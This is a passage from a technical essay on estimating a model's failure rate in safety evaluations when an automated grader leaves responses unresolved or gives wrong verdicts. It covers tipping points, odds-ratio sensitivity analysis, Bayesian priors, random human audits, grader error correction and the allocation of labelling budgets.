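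Sampling error is another problem when failures are rare. The 80% detection rate comes from 20 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. That uncertainty alone would make the estimated failure rate range from 5.4% to 7.8%.

### Why agreement between graders is weak evidence

The shadow variable calculation treats the first grader's verdicts as correct. If the two graders make the same mistakes, the second will look more accurate than it is.

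Shared mistakes are common, even between models from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with trusted labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on RewardBench, a general benchmark, and 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. The number of independent graders that would give as much information is roughly

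n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

It is about 1.4 for these three graders on the safety comparisons. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their judgments with the majority view of 100 people. By the same formula, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Using a different type of grader may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated a decision model's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors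 were independent.

Shared errors could badly distort the estimate in the invented evaluation. Suppose that 20 of the 880 graded non-failures were failures that both graders missed. The second grader's true detection rate would then be 40% (16 of 40) instead of 80%, and its 35 "failure" labels on unresolved responses would imply about 86 failures among them. Adding the 20 graded failures and the 20 missed ones gives an overall rate of 12.6%, more than double the original estimate. This rate is also above the no-assumption range, because that range relies on the graded verdicts being correct.

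A weaker second grader may sometimes be the better choice, because the shadow variable method can tolerate an inaccurate proxy more easily than one that makes the same errors as the first grader. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading commercial models and small open ones on RewardBench, although the small models were much less accurate. But a low error correlation on resolved items doesn't show that the correlation is also low on unresolved ones.

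*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that some graders substantially overrated models from their own provider, and recommends measuring each grader's errors on each evaluated model against true labels. Such labels can help more than any assumption in this section. Manski points out in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that the trade-off between strong and believable conclusions applies to a given set of data, and that better data can ease it.

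## How different must the unresolved items be before the conclusion changes?

An evaluator who can't defend any single assumption about the unresolved responses can try several and see where the conclusion changes. The usual method is to use one number, called a sensitivity parameter, to describe how much unresolved responses differ from resolved ones, and to recalculate the failure rate for many values of it. In the invented evaluation, the rate is 2.2% when the parameter is set so that unresolved responses fail as often as resolved ones, and 12.0% at the extreme where they all fail.

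The verdicts can't show which assumption about the unresolved items is right. For that reason, *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), a US National Research Council report on trials in which patients drop out, recommends repeating the calculation under different assumptions to see how far the conclusion depends on them, and treats this step as essential.

### Three ways to set the dial

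The simplest parameter is u, the failure rate among unresolved responses. With r for the share resolved and f for the failure rate among resolved responses, the formula is the one used throughout:

failure rate = r × f + (1 − r) × u

An evaluator can also use the difference between the two groups, d = u − f. The formula then becomes

failure rate = f + (1 − r) × d

If the difference is zero, the overall rate equals the resolved-only rate. In the invented evaluation, each 10 points of difference adds one point to the overall rate. This method also works for scores. In the Brazilian-Portuguese evaluation by Menezes and colleagues, the grader refused two of six safety prompts. A model that averaged 9.75 on the other four would drop to 9.00 overall if its two missing scores averaged 2.25 points lower.

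The third version compares odds, which are failures divided by non-failures. Among the resolved responses the odds are 20 to 880, or 1 to 44. The parameter θ is the odds among unresolved responses divided by the odds among resolved ones:

θ = [u / (1 − u)] / [f / (1 − f)]

Solving for u gives

u = θf / (1 − f + θf)

Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, call θ the informative missingness odds ratio. A value of 1 means that unresolved responses fail as often as resolved ones, 0 means that none of them fail, and infinity means that all of them do. Because θ is a ratio of odds, every value gives a possible failure rate. With a ratio of failure rates, a value of 50 would give unresolved responses a failure rate of 111%.

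| Odds ratio | Failure rate among unresolved | Difference from resolved | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.2 points | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% | +8.0 points | 3.0% |
| 10 | 18.5% | +16.3 points | 3.9% |
| 20 | 31.3% | +29.0 points | 5.1% |
| Infinity | 100% | +97.8 points | 12.0% |

The odds ratio also compares the odds that a failure goes unresolved with the odds that a non-failure does. White and Higgins (2009) define it this way in *Meta-analysis with missing data*. Someone who knows the grader well may find it easier to think about how often it leaves harmful text unresolved than about what the unresolved items contain, and both approaches give the same odds ratio. In the earlier comparison, the odds ratio is 0.9 in World A and 66 in World B.

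### The tipping point

The tipping point is the value of the parameter at which the conclusion changes. Here the conclusion is that the model passes a release threshold T of 5%. Setting the overall rate equal to T and solving for u gives

u = (T − r × f) / (1 − r) = (5.0% − 2.0%) / 0.1 = 30%

The evaluation reaches the threshold if 30 of the 100 unresolved responses are failures, and exceeds it at 31. A 30% failure rate is 13.5 times the 2.2% rate among resolved responses, and the odds of failure are about 19 times as high (30 to 70, compared with 1 to 44). For this to happen, the grader would have to leave 60% of all failures unresolved (30 of 50) but only 7% of non-failures (70 of 950).

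The answer depends largely on how many responses are unresolved. The next table keeps the test at 1,000 responses with 20 graded failures and varies the rest.

| Unresolved responses | Share that must be failures to reach 5% | Odds ratio at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | Infinity |
| 50 | 60% | 70 |
| 100 | 30% | 19 |
| 200 | 15% | 7 |
| 400 | 7.5% | 2.4 |

The model's overall failure rate can't exceed the threshold if 30 or fewer responses are unresolved, whatever those responses contain. With 400 unresolved, the overall rate can exceed it even if the unresolved responses fail only modestly more often than the resolved ones.

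The tipping point also depends on what counts as the conclusion, as *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) warns. Suppose the developer's rule required the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, not just the estimate, to stay at or below 5%. By a normal approximation, the upper limit would reach 5% if about 22% of unresolved responses were failures. If the evaluator instead fixes the odds ratio, the tipping point is an odds ratio of about 9, or a failure rate of only 17% among unresolved responses. This rate is lower because any error in the failure rate for resolved responses now also affects the rate for unresolved ones.

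The odds ratio of 19 is large partly because it compares the unresolved responses with all the resolved ones, most of which answered low-risk prompts. A developer could therefore mislead readers by presenting it as proof that the result is safe. In the risk split used earlier, 80 of the 100 unresolved responses are to high-risk prompts, where 12.5% of resolved responses failed. If the evaluator applies one odds ratio within each risk category, the overall failure rate is 3.0% at an odds ratio of 1 and reaches 5% at an odds ratio of about 4. Both calculations need the same 30 failures among the unresolved responses to reach 5%. The size of a tipping point depends on the assumptions behind it, and *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) cautions against judging it without considering those assumptions.

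Separating the causes of missing verdicts can move the tipping point the other way. If random network faults account for 60 of the unresolved responses and grader refusals for 40, the evaluator can set the faults aside, as in the earlier calculation. The failure rate among the remaining 940 responses then reaches 5% only if at least 27 of the 40 responses the grader refused to grade, about two-thirds, are failures.

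### Evidence for a plausible span

A tipping point is useful only if people can judge whether the true value might lie beyond it. Evaluators therefore need a plausible span for the parameter, from the lowest to the highest value they would take seriously.

Evaluators can't borrow a range of odds ratios from medicine. Higgins and colleagues illustrate their method with odds ratios of one-half and 2 in trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, and also plot values up to 5. Among patients whose outcomes were observed, 46% improved on the drug and 21% on placebo. When an outcome is that common, moderate odds ratios make a large difference, and an odds ratio of 5 turns 21% into 57%. In the invented evaluation, it turns 2.2% into only 10%. Odds ratios from one-half to 2 would give an overall rate of 2.1% to 2.4%, which looks stable only because that range of odds ratios is far too narrow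 for a rare outcome.

Earlier human audits are better evidence. In the earlier example, people found 12 failures among 100 unresolved responses from the previous version of the model, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate reaches about 20%. The evaluator also has to decide what carries over to the new version. If the old model's resolved responses failed 1.5% of the time, the odds ratio between its unresolved and resolved responses was about 9. Reusing the 12% rate gives the new model an overall failure rate of 3.2%, but reusing the odds ratio gives 3.7%, because the new model fails more often in general. Neither choice is obviously right, so the span should cover both.

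Audits from other settings can badly mislead. Researchers who study ways to quit smoking often assume that everyone who drops out of a trial is still smoking. Jackson, Mason and colleagues (2012), in *An exploration of the missing data mechanism*, note that some of the evidence for this assumption came from only 50 people with missing outcomes in a hospital trial. In the internet trial they examined, 1,036 of 1,758 participants had no recorded outcome. Using the number of calls and emails it had taken to get an answer from the others, they estimated that 14% to 19% of the missing participants had quit, compared with 22% of those who answered. Their estimate relies on a model and the evidence behind it is weak, but it is well above the zero that researchers often assume. An audit of one grader's refusals may be just as poor a guide to another's. Labelling some of the current unresolved responses,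 as the next section explains, would avoid this problem.

Evaluators without an audit can look at the worst category in their own test. High-risk prompts had the highest resolved-only failure rate, 12.5%. If all 100 unresolved responses failed at that rate, the overall rate would be 3.3%. They would have to fail 2.4 times as often as that category for the overall rate to reach the threshold. The worst category's rate is a useful benchmark but a poor upper limit, because the grader may have refused to grade the most harmful responses.

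Experts can also supply a span. For an automated grader, these would be people who have read its logs and many unresolved responses. In *A general method for elicitation, imputation, and sensitivity analysis*, Tompsett, Sutton and colleagues (2020) asked smoking researchers for the percentage of missing participants who had quit, with a text box for explaining their answers, and then converted the percentages to a log-odds scale. Safety evaluators should do the same, since few people have intuitions about odds ratios. Only five of the 15 researchers invited replied, so even a carefully designed questionnaire may give little basis for a span.

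Written reasons help separate informed answers from careless ones. *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* (Mason, Grieve and colleagues, 2020) reports 68 responses from 113 experts invited for a trial of psychological support for intensive-care patients. The researchers rejected nine, partly because the written explanations showed that the experts had misunderstood the task, and had high confidence in only 23 of the remaining 59. Reasons also let an outsider challenge the span. For example, a critic can check the explanation in "at most 15%, because most refusals are to prompts our model always declines".

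### Fixing the span before the results

Like the caps discussed earlier, a span is more believable if the developer chose it before seeing the counts. A developer that already knows the tipping point is an odds ratio of 19 may decide, even in good faith, that 15 is the highest plausible value. Mason and colleagues observe that researchers typically judge whether a tipping point is plausible after seeing the results.

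Mason's own team faced this problem in an earlier study, *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* (Mason, Gomes and colleagues, 2017). The team asked surgeons and nurses about missing data in a trial of two operations for ruptured aneurysms after the trial's main results had come out. All 26 who replied had at least some familiarity with those results, and 15 had read the paper reporting them. The team found little difference between those who knew the findings and those who did not, but still recommends asking experts before anyone knows the results.

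The National Research Council recommends that trial sponsors specify their methods for missing data in the study protocol, state the assumptions in terms clinicians can understand, and treat sensitivity analysis as a mandatory part of the primary report. An equivalent plan for a safety evaluation would set in advance the version of the parameter, its range, the prompt categories and the rule for passing. It should also say which causes of missing verdicts get their own range, because a developer that separates refusals from network faults after seeing the counts has another way to influence its result.

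Developers can do all this before the test because none of it depends on the counts. They will know from a pilot roughly how often the grader refuses, and they can revise the span for the next evaluation if a human audit proves it wrong.

### Two models may need two settings

Comparing two models requires a parameter for each. Using the same value for both is convenient but assumes that the grader treats their failures alike. This assumption could be wrong if one model's failures are long, explicit instructions that the grader refuses to grade, while the other's are short and vague enough to get a verdict.

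In the earlier comparison, the developer's model had 20 graded failures and 100 unresolved responses, and its rival had 40 and 20. With an odds ratio of 15 for both, the developer's model still has the lower failure rate, at 4.5% against 4.8%. The ranking reverses if the shared odds ratio rises above about 18. It also reverses if the odds ratio is 15 for the developer's model but 1 for the rival, which gives rates of 4.5% and 4.1%.

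*A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) shows how much assumptions about missing outcomes can change a result, using data on 489 people in a study of group support for quitting smoking. The result is an odds ratio for still smoking, where a value below 1 favors the support. It stayed between 0.62 and 0.72 when the same assumption was applied to both groups, whether that meant treating the data as missing at random, counting everyone missing as smoking, or carrying forward each person's earlier status. Applying different assumptions to the two groups gave results from 0.40 to 1.05, from a large benefit to a slight harm. With milder departures from missingness at random, in which the odds changed by a factor of two, the results ranged only from 0.59 to 0.79.

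White's *Sensitivity analysis for informatively missing data in meta-analysis* recommends testing odds ratios that are equal in both groups as well as ones that differ. For two language models, a grid with one model's odds ratio on each axis would show which combinations reverse the ranking.

### Putting a prior on the parameter

A span treats every value inside it alike and rules out everything outside. A Bayesian evaluator instead assigns probabilities to the values, in what statisticians call a prior distribution. White and Higgins give the logarithm of the odds ratio a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s:

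log θ ~ Normal(m, s²)

In one of their examples, m is 0 and s is 2, which gives the odds ratio a median of 1 and a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 50. For the invented evaluation, the logarithm of the tipping point is 2.94, which is 1.47 standard deviations above the mean. Ignoring sampling error, the chance that the true failure rate exceeds 5% is therefore about 7%. The table gives this chance under other priors.

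| Median odds ratio | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Chance that the failure rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 25% |

The result is a single probability, which is convenient for making a decision, but that probability comes almost entirely from the prior, so a bigger test would hardly change it. The National Research Council considers this kind of averaging suitable when reliable prior information is available.

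A prior that reflects real uncertainty about the missing data usually makes the answer less certain. In the aneurysm trial, 21% of surviving patients had not reported their quality of life after three months. If those data were missing at random, the newer operation improved quality of life by 0.062 on a scale where 1 is perfect health, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.130. Combining the experts' priors gave 0.076, with an interval nearly twice as wide, from −0.054 to 0.198. The chance of a clinically important benefit was 38% under the most skeptical expert's prior and 100% under the most enthusiastic expert's. An evaluator who pools such opinions should also publish the results under the most extreme ones.

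### Is the parameter just guesswork?

Critics can fairly object that this method replaces missing data with opinion. Nobody has measured θ, experts may know little about it, and a developer can use a formula and a questionnaire to make a convenient number look rigorous. Jackson and colleagues, who promote the method, accept that any analysis with missing data is only as good as its assumptions are plausible.

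But a developer that reports 2.2% as the failure rate over all responses has also assumed an odds ratio of 1, without saying so. There is no particular reason to think that value is correct, and other fields use very different ones. Jackson and colleagues estimate that about 80% of reports on smoking trials count every missing participant as a smoker, which is equivalent to assuming an infinite odds ratio.

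This reply shows that nobody can avoid guessing, but it doesn't justify any particular guess. The tipping point helps because it requires a less precise guess. People who disagree about whether 5% or 15% of the unresolved responses are failures can still agree that the figure is below the tipping point of 30%, in which case their disagreement doesn't affect whether the model passes. If some of them think 40% is plausible, perhaps because the grader tends to refuse to grade responses that contain working instructions, the National Research Council advises treating the result as equivocal.

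## What can a sample of human labels settle?

Human reviewers can label some of the unresolved responses so that the evaluator doesn't have to assume how many are failures. In the invented evaluation, they could read all 100. When a large test leaves thousands unresolved, labeling a random sample is enough for a good estimate.

The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this in 1946 for surveys that some people don't answer. Their plan was to mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone, then send interviewers to a random subsample of those who had not replied (Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel 2018, *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*). Statistical agencies still use this method. The US Census Bureau follows up a subsample of the households that don't respond to the mail and telephone stages of its American Community Survey, according to the research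 organisation NORC. A Canadian survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample (Mather, Boulet and Brennan 2024, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*).

### Reviewing a random half

Suppose a program picks 50 of the 100 unresolved responses at random, and reviewers find that 10 of them are failures. The Hansen and Hurwitz estimator, which *Method of estimation in the presence of non-response and measurement errors simultaneously* (2014) gives as a weighted average of the two groups, is the formula used throughout, with the rate among reviewed responses in place of u:

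failure rate = 0.9 × 2.22% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.0%

Each reviewed response stands for two unresolved ones, so the 10 failures count as 20. This estimate doesn't depend on why the verdicts are missing. Even if the grader left exactly the most harmful responses unresolved, a random half of those responses would still be representative of them all.

Another random 50 might have contained 7 failures or 13, so the estimate needs a confidence limit. The right limit depends on what the rate describes. If it describes only these 1,000 responses, the only source of chance is which 50 of the 100 the program picked. If 29 of the 100 were failures, a random 50 would contain 10 or fewer only 3.8% of the time. With 28 failures, this would happen 5.9% of the time. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore 28 failures, which puts the upper limit on the overall rate at (20 + 28)/1,000, or 4.8%.

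If the reported rate is meant to cover the wider population of similar prompts, the 100 unresolved responses are also a sample. The exact binomial upper limit for 10 failures in 50 is 31.6%, so the upper limit on the overall rate is 2.0% + 0.1 × 31.6%, or 5.2%. This calculation ignores sampling error in the 20 graded failures and in the unresolved share. Including that error, with an approximate likelihood method, raises the limit to about 5.3%.

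The two limits fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. We can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of these 1,000 responses are failures, but the model may still fail on more than 5% of similar prompts.

Reviewing the other 50 would hardly change the upper limit for the population. If all 100 contained 20 failures, the rate for these responses would be exactly 4.0%, but the population limit would still be 5.2%, because 40 failures in 1,000 responses is a fairly small sample. A larger test would help more. Adding prompts could not narrow the no-assumption range before the review, but once people label a random half of the unresolved responses, a test of 10,000 responses in the same proportions would lower the population limit to about 4.4%.

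### Why convenient items don't work

The calculation is valid only because the 50 responses were chosen at random. Suppose the reviewers instead read the 50 shortest unresolved responses to save time and find one failure. Doubling that count would give an overall rate of 2.2%, but short responses are often refusals, and any number of the 50 unread, longer responses could be failures. The labels still narrow the range from 2.0–12.0% to 2.1–7.1%, but they don't justify a single figure.

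Survey staff face the same temptation. Thompson and colleagues describe analysts who pursue "quick wins", meaning the reluctant people who seem most like those who have already answered.

Responses that the grader resolves on a second attempt are another convenience sample. If rerunning it on 100 unresolved responses produces 60 verdicts, the evaluator should keep them, but they are weak evidence about the 40 responses that failed twice. It is best to finish all retries and repairs before drawing the random sample for human labeling from whatever is left.

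Retrying the grader after drawing the sample causes a less obvious bias. Suppose reviewers have found the 10 failures in their random 50, and someone then reruns the grader on the other 50. It correctly labels 30 of them "non-failure", leaving 20 unresolved. The evaluator assumes that these 20 fail at the reviewers' rate of 20%, which adds 4 failures, and reports (20 + 10 + 4)/1,000, or 3.4%. But that rate comes from a mix of easy and hard responses, so it shouldn't be applied to the last 20, which are all hard.

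Rerunning the grader on the reviewed responses too would expose the problem. If it also resolves 30 of those, and none of the 30 is a failure, then all 10 failures are among the 20 it cannot resolve. Half of the responses it cannot resolve are then failures, so the unreviewed 20 should contain about 10, and the estimate goes back to 4.0%.

Thompson and colleagues discuss an equivalent problem in surveys, where people outside the subsample reply late. Ignoring these replies avoids bias if everyone in the subsample answers, but many survey managers find it "extremely distasteful" to throw data away. The Census Bureau includes them and accepts some bias, but draws its subsample late so that few replies arrive afterward.

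### When reviewers cannot decide

Human reviewers may also leave items unresolved. Suppose they label 10 of the 50 as failures and 34 as non-failures, and cannot decide about 6. Leaving out the 6 would repeat the mistake of the resolved-only rate. The overall estimate is 4.0% if none of the 6 are failures and 5.2% if all of them are. Each undecided response widens the range by 0.2 percentage points, twice as much as an ordinary unresolved one, because each response in the sample represents two unresolved responses.

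*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written medical notes, describes a clinician's review of ten items that a panel of models had cut. The clinician found no mistaken cuts but abstained on two. The study reports this as zero errors out of ten, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 25.9%, and also as zero out of eight. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the two undecided cuts were mistakes. Counting both as errors would give two out of ten and an upper limit of 50.7%.

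The study attributes both abstentions to the material the clinician received, since most items showed only part of the note. Evaluators can avoid such abstentions by giving reviewers the full prompt, the full response and, for an agent, the record of its actions, along with a written definition of a failure. A second reviewer can settle some of the remaining cases. If competent people still disagree, the evaluator should report the range.

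### When the grader's verdicts are wrong

The calculations so far have treated all 900 verdicts as correct, but some will be wrong. Correcting for these mistakes requires the grader's detection rate D (the share of true failures that it labels as failures) and its false-alarm rate A (the share of true non-failures that it labels as failures).

If f is the true failure rate among resolved responses, the graded rate g is the sum of detected failures and false alarms, as in the earlier calculation with a second grader:

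g = f × D + (1 − f) × A

Solving for f gives

f = (g − A) / (D − A)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it works only if D is larger than A. In the invented evaluation, g is 20/900, or 2.22%. With a detection rate (D) of 60% and a false-alarm rate (A) of 0.5%, f is 2.9%, or about 26 failures among the 900. The grader found 16 of them, missed 10 and raised 4 false alarms.

The correction applies only to the resolved responses, so the unresolved ones have to be added back afterwards. The table shows the result both with no assumption about the 100 unresolved responses and with the reviewers' estimate of 20 failures.

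| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Failures among the 900 resolved | Range with nothing assumed about the unresolved | Estimate with 20 unresolved failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 2.0% to 12.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 14 | 1.4% to 11.4% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 26 | 2.6% to 12.6% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 39 | 3.9% to 13.9% | 5.9% |

If both error rates are known, wrong verdicts shift the range without widening it. The shift can be up or down, and in the last row it moves the estimate past the threshold.

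When failures are rare, small changes in the false-alarm rate change the estimate a lot. A false-alarm rate of 2.2% would account for all 20 graded failures, and any higher rate would make the formula's estimate negative.

Evaluators must measure both error rates only on responses that received a verdict. If the calibration test counted an unresolved failure as a miss, the detection rate would already account for the missing verdicts, and adding the unresolved responses back would count them twice.

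### An audit of safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable an automated grader's verdicts can be when someone is attacking the model. The study sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to elaborate automated jailbreaks. A grader called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They judged 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless.

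The study then tried four other graders on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the graders did only slightly better than that. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. When the attacker asked directly, one grader was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Combining graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

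These figures may understate how accurate a grader is on an ordinary safety test, because the audit included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. It left out the plain refusals that make up most of such a test and are easy to classify. A grader near chance on the audited responses could still classify most of an ordinary test correctly. The audit also measures how often a flag is correct, not the share of harmful responses detected. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, because most were obvious refusals and would have used up the labelling budget, so the number of harmful responses it missed is unknown.

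The study corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of alarms that are real. This can reverse a ranking, as it did in one comparison where a method that tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the most harmful-looking response had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. But the correction can only lower a failure rate. If 22% of the 20 graded failures in the invented evaluation were real, about 4 would remain, and any failures among the 880 graded non-failures would still be uncounted.

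The researchers also avoided testing commercial models, partly because submitting harmful material for grading often got their accounts suspended. They point out that an interrupted run could bias the sample. A suspension partway through a test would leave later items unresolved because of what earlier ones contained.

### Working with limits on the grader's errors

Nobody knows a grader's exact error rates, but evaluators may be able to show that they don't exceed some limit. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) works out what such a limit implies. It first proves that without one, a panel of graders of any size provides no information about the true failure rate, because the graders' errors could be related in any way. Assuming that failures tend to attract more "failure" votes than non-failures doesn't help either, because this assumption is weak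 enough that the votes could still carry no information.

If the detection rate is at least D and the false-alarm rate is at most A, then

(g − A) / (1 − A) ≤ f ≤ g / D

At the upper end, the grader raises no false alarms and misses as many failures as the limit allows. At the lower end, it catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as possible.

Limits like these can come from a modest calibration test. If a grader catches 16 of 20 known failures, its detection rate is at least 60% with 95% confidence. If it raises no false alarms on 300 known non-failures, its false-alarm rate is at most 1%, also with 95% confidence. With these limits, the 900 resolved responses contain between 11 and 33 failures. Combining this with the unresolved responses gives

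- 1.1% to 13.3% if nothing is assumed about them
- 3.1% to 5.3% if 20 of them are failures, as the reviewers estimate

The second range does not include the sampling error in the reviewers' 20. Before the review, missing verdicts account for 10 of the range's 12.2 points of width. After the review, possible errors in the verdicts are a serious problem on their own.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer test their method on 1,000 texts. Experts had judged 65% of them toxic, and GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had each labelled every text. Given each model's measured error rates, the toxic share had to lie between 49.7% and 70.7%. Cautious limits on those error rates widened this to 46.8–74.4%. When they kept only the number of "toxic" votes for each text, not which model cast them, the first range nearly doubled in width, to 34.8–73.1%. A developer that uses a panel should therefore store every member's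 verdict.

The method requires every grader to answer yes or no. At one point, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer describe a model as abstaining when it did not flag a text. Treating a real abstention as a "no" would be dangerous. Suppose an evaluator records the 100 unresolved responses as "non-failure" and assumes a detection rate of at least 80%. The formula then puts the failure rate at no more than 2.0%/0.8, or 2.5%. But if 20 of the 100 are failures, the true rate is 4.0%, even if all the verdicts the grader gave are correct. The grader has flagged only 20 of 40 failures, so its detection rate over the whole test is 50%.

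*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on the grader's error rates to get a single estimate of the failure rate. The method starts with a small set of responses labelled by both humans and the grader, and a much larger set labelled only by the grader. It then finds the combination of failure rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that makes all of these labels most likely, while keeping the last two rates within intervals calculated from the human labels. If a grader caught 16 of 20 failures, for example, the method would keep its detection rate between about 67% and 87%.

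These are 75% intervals, so they will miss the true rate fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from one small sample to the next. On a set of human-labelled safety data, their method reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that sorted responses by the grader's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when there were few human labels. The method works well for getting an accurate estimate on a small labelling budget. It is less suited to proving that a rate is below a limit, because their analysis shows that if the error rates are fixed at the wrong values, the resulting bias does not disappear as the test grows.

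In their analysis, when the true failure rate is 4%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate 24 times as much as the same error in the detection rate.

Shen and colleagues assume that every response has a yes-or-no verdict and that the human-labelled responses come from the same population as the rest. If an evaluator drops the unresolved responses to satisfy the first assumption, the estimate covers only the resolved ones. Sometimes this makes no practical difference because so few are unresolved. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which also combines human and model labels, 19 of 413,581 model judgments on one benchmark were unreadable. When 10% of responses are unresolved, the evaluator has to add their contribution back into the overall failure rate.

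### Error rates that do not carry over

Calibration takes work, so evaluators like to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. This fails if a new model produces responses that are harder for the grader to classify. Suppose a grader detects 80% of failures in the calibration test but only 60% of a new model's, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on both. If 3% of the new model's resolved responses are failures, the grader will flag about 2.3% of all resolved responses. Correcting that figure with the old detection rate gives 2.2%, about a quarter below the true rate of 3%.

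Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, study this for agents, whose graders read a trajectory, the full record of a run. They cite an earlier analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had succeeded. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. For an evaluator counting failures, the share of successes wrongly counted as failures would rise from 12–16% to 52–82%. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that length may not be the cause, but an agent with longer trajectories would look much worse than it is.

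In a simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's success rate with the same two error rates left some of the rates off by up to 25 percentage points, and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* advises evaluators to check a grader's reliability on the specific task.

If some kinds of trajectory have no calibration labels, Ameur and colleagues let the success rate in that part of the test be anything from 0% to 100%. This treats uncalibrated verdicts the way the no-assumption range treats missing ones, and the widths of the two ranges add. In the invented evaluation, 50 of the 900 resolved responses might be of a kind on which nobody had tested the grader. If all 20 graded failures were among the other 850, the range for the failure rate would be 2.0% to 17.0%.

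The remedy they prefer is a random human audit. The evaluator predicts a label for every item, usually from the grader's verdict, then corrects the average prediction using the items that people checked:

estimate = average of predictions + average correction

For an audited item, the correction is the human label minus the prediction, with that difference divided by the item's probability of being audited. For any other item, it is zero. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are very inaccurate, provided that an item's own human label isn't used to make its prediction. In the four-agent simulation, no agent's estimated success rate was off by more than 0.3 percentage points on average.

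Ameur and colleagues assume a yes-or-no verdict for every run, but their argument for the audit doesn't depend on that assumption. An evaluator can treat "unresolved" as a third verdict, as long as every unresolved item has a known chance of human review. One audit then covers both missing and wrong verdicts.

### Splitting the labelling budget

A developer that can afford 100 human labels has to decide how many to spend on unresolved responses and how many on checking verdicts. The usual guide is Neyman allocation, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies to language models. It makes the number of labels in each group proportional to

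group size × standard deviation of the true labels in the group

For yes-or-no labels with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest when half the labels are failures and zero when all the labels are the same. The table assumes that 80% of the graded failures are real and that 20% of the unresolved responses are failures. The number of failures that the grader missed among the 880 graded non-failures is unknown.

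| Assumed failure rate among graded non-failures | Labels for the 20 graded failures | Labels for the 880 graded non-failures | Labels for the 100 unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 37 | 53 |
| 1% | 6 | 65 | 29 |

If the grader misses almost no failures, most of the human labels should go to the unresolved responses. But if even 1% of the responses it graded as non-failures are actually failures, about two-thirds of the labels should go to the graded non-failures, because there are so many of them.

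The first row is risky to assume, because an evaluator who believes that the grader misses nothing will never check for misses. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses graders' outputs to predict where human labels will vary. In one of its datasets, human labels did not vary within the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels from those groups to others had only benefits. An evaluator running a new test can't know this beforehand, so Ameur and colleagues give every item a minimum chance of review. They also start with a small random pilot to see where the labels vary, and then allocate the rest.

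Optimizing how labels are divided often gains little. In their largest simulation, the pilot method came within 2% of the lowest possible variance, but spreading labels evenly was only about 8% above it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, finds that varying the share of items reviewed saves up to 12.9% of human labels when the grader predicts human ratings much better on some items than on others, but barely 2% when the difference is moderate.

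Kim mainly asks how many human labels an evaluator needs. If the grader's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human labels and 2,000 grader ratings are as informative as 200 human labels alone. If the grader's ratings explain none of it, the evaluator needs all 200. Unresolved responses have no rating from the grader, so this reduction in human labels doesn't apply to them unless a second grader can label them.

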